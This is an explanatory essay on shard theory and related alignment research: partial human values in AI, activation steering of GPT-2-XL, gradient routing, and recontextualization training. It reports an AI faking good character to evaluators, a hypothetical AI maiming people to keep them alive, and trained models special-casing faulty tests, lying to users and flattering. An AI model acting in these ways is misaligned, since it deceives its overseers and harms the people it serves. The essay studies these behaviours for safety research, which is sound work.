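A commenter noted that people with bad characters often give themselves away, even in situations that are obviously tests, and suggested that this is because humans evolved among judges about as clever as themselves. The commenter expected faking good character to become easier as an AI grew more capable than its judges. If so, trainers might need to keep an AI's abilities near their own while its values form.

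### Is a mixture of values good enough?

Turner thinks an AI can turn out well even if some of its values are wrong. An AI that cares about both people and paperclips will choose plans that serve both, and one plan can often do this with little extra effort, just as someone who wants bananas and apples can buy both in one trip to the shop. An AI could therefore give human values half of the weight in its decisions and lose less than half of what it could achieve for its other values. Turner concluded that total failure is easier to prevent than many people think, and that total success, such as an AI that cares only about diamonds, is harder to achieve.

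He also thought people would get nothing if an AI's concern for them fell below some threshold. Someone who avoids spiders only when they see one may decide that the aversion is silly, because spiders are interesting, and get rid of it through exposure therapy. An AI might get rid of a weak concern for people in a similar way.

Garrett Baker accepted much of this picture but reached a gloomier conclusion in *Pessimistic Shard Theory* (January 2023). He argued that if some concern for people takes little effort to produce, we may get an AI that keeps us alive without caring how we live. In his example, an AI wants diamonds, power and for nobody to die. It notices that removing people's limbs would serve all three values, because people without arms and legs get into fewer fights and can't jump off bridges, and the AI would end up with more diamonds and power. Alignment researchers call outcomes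 with vast suffering s-risks, and some consider them worse than extinction.

Baker compared this AI with adults who love their dying parents enough to keep them alive but not enough to put their comfort first. He guessed that a random person given godlike power would have a 40 per cent chance of producing such an outcome, or perhaps 5 per cent if the person's values were first idealised through reflection. Commenters objected that most of his human examples showed bad reasoning, which a superintelligence would avoid, and that an AI able to end hunger and disease might leave people better off even if it wrongly refused to let them die. Baker agreed that the examples were poor. The argument mainly depends on an AI that cares about people's survival and little else, and shard theory gives no reason to expect this rather than a broader concern for them.

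The hopeful case thus depends on premises that the theory allows but does not supply:

| Claim | Support from shard theory | Further premise |
|---|---|---|
| An AI trained by reward need not want reward | Credit goes to whatever computations were active | Thoughts about reward play little part in earning it |
| It will have several values | Different rewards strengthen different computations | The values don't merge as the AI becomes more capable |
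| Some of its values will favour people | None in particular | The rewards attach to people's welfare, not to their approval |
| A partial concern for people is enough | Several shards can influence one plan | The concern is broad, and survives reflection |
| Trainers can choose the values | Values depend on the history of rewards | The dependence is regular enough to predict |

Soares's objections to the diamond plan mostly concerned the fourth and fifth rows. Pope and Turner could be entirely right about how reward forms shards even if every premise in the right-hand column were false.

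### Adding a direction to a language model

In December 2022, Turner said he would become more pessimistic if treating reward and loss as a chisel did not lead, within about a year, to experimentally verified insights that researchers would otherwise have missed. The maze experiments followed in March 2023, and in May his team applied the same kind of vector arithmetic to GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

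To steer the model towards affection, the team ran it on the word "Love" and recorded its activations at the sixth of its 48 layers. They did the same for "Hate", subtracted those activations from the ones for "Love", and multiplied the difference by 5. They then added the result to the model's activations at that layer as it read a new prompt. When the prompt began a sentence about hating someone, the model often finished it with declarations of love. The method needs no training or labelled examples, only a pair of contrasting prompts and a few trials to find a suitable layer and multiplier. If the multiplier is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

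Steering requires that a network represent some features as directions in its activations, so that adding a direction strengthens a feature, but it doesn't require shard theory. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already steered a smaller GPT-2 in 2022 with vectors they found by optimisation. Turner's work on shards may have led him to try the method, but the theory fails his own test, since others were reaching similar techniques without it. The result is also weak evidence about how the model acquired its values, because GPT-2-XL learned from text alone and never received a reward.

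Prompting is now a strong alternative to steering vectors. Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained steering vectors that raised the scores of Gemini 1.5 models on a test of truthfulness by more than 10 per cent. After an update to Gemini, well-chosen prompts worked much better and the vectors no longer beat them. In January 2025 the team reported that it had ended the project. On AxBench, a Stanford benchmark from the same month, prompting also steered models better than any of the methods that edit their activations. Steering vectors remain useful for research, as with Anthropic's persona vectors, because they let an experimenter change something inside a model without changing its instructions.

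### Deciding where learning goes

Turner had argued in 2022 that neither genes nor programmers could know in advance where a network would store a concept. Gradient routing, which he published with Alex Cloud and others in December 2024, gets round this by deciding the place beforehand. During training, the researchers multiply each update by a mask that depends on the example:

new θ = θ − α · m(x) · ∇L(x)

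The parameters θ and the step size α are as before, and L(x) is the model's error on the example x. The mask m(x) holds a number for each parameter, often just 0 or 1. Where it is 0, the example changes nothing. (The published method can also mask the signal partway through the network, which has much the same purpose.)

In the example of the baby with two weights, her first rewarded grab also made her more likely to grab near adults without juice. Trainers could assign the credit themselves by setting the mask to 1 for the juice weight and 0 for the adult weight, so that only the juice weight rises, to 0.5. She then grabs juice 62 per cent of the time whether or not an adult is there, and still grabs 50 per cent of the time near adults without juice.

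Cloud, Turner and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. Training on images of 0 to 4 updated only the part of the network that produced one half of those numbers, and training on images of 5 to 9 updated only the part that produced the other half. A second network, given only one half, could not properly reconstruct the digits assigned to the other. In a grid world, the researchers trained an agent to learn two goals, reaching a diamond and reaching a ghost, in separate modules. They could then switch off the ghost module, even though they had checked only some of the training episodes.

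That last result is possible because the labels need not be complete. Once part of the network handles a subject, unlabelled examples of it tend to activate that part and be learned there. This resembles gradient starvation, which Turner had used to defend his account of reward.

The grid-world agent comes close to having two shards, since each module drives one behaviour and the researchers could remove one and keep the other. But the researchers built this separation, so the agent shows only that contextual influences can be kept apart. This doesn't establish the theory's claim that ordinary training keeps them apart. Gradient routing would be just as useful if that claim were false, and might be more useful, because a network that didn't separate its own goals would need more help.

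In December 2025, Igor Shilov, Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with deleting unwanted material before training. They used a variant of gradient routing to confine knowledge of biology to chosen parameters in a model trained on Wikipedia, then removed those parameters. When some of the labels were wrong, this gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than deleting the labelled articles did. Recovering the lost knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. However, the models were small, and confining a subject such as biology is easier than confining a disposition such as dishonesty, because nobody can sort training data as neatly by disposition.

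### Later work with Cloud

Turner and Cloud continued to supervise new researchers together, and LessWrong's *Shard Theory* entry lists their call for applicants from December 2025. Two of their 2025 projects start from the observation that a model's behaviour doesn't show which computations it contains.

In one paper, Bruce Lee, Cloud, Turner and colleagues studied models that had been trained to suppress an ability. A little further training usually brings the ability back, which suggests that the computations behind it are still there. The researchers therefore trained a fresh network to imitate the suppressed model's outputs, and it learned the remaining behaviour without the hidden ability. To save computing power, they also tried starting from a copy of the suppressed model damaged with random noise. On small synthetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model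 trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power and needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. A developer with reliable labels and money for a full training run could filter the data instead.

The other project, by Azarbal, Gillioz, Cloud, Turner and colleagues, reverses the earlier experiment in which deleting a prompt that encouraged hacking made a model cheat more. In the new method, called recontextualization, a model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if it had written them under a prompt that allows it. In the notation of the update rule, this raises log π(a | s), where *a* is the answer and *s* is the more permissive prompt. The model learns to behave well even when it has permission not to, and any cheating that slips through becomes linked to the permission instead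 of to ordinary requests.

Recontextualization reduced several kinds of misbehaviour, including special-casing of faulty tests, lying to users and flattery, without a better reward signal. That is useful if trainers can't detect every bad answer, and it fits Turner's view that the reward doesn't have to describe the goal. It fits the persona model equally well, for the same reason that inoculation prompting does. The two methods are similar and may share a weakness, so developers would need to test recontextualized models under permissive prompts as well as ordinary ones.
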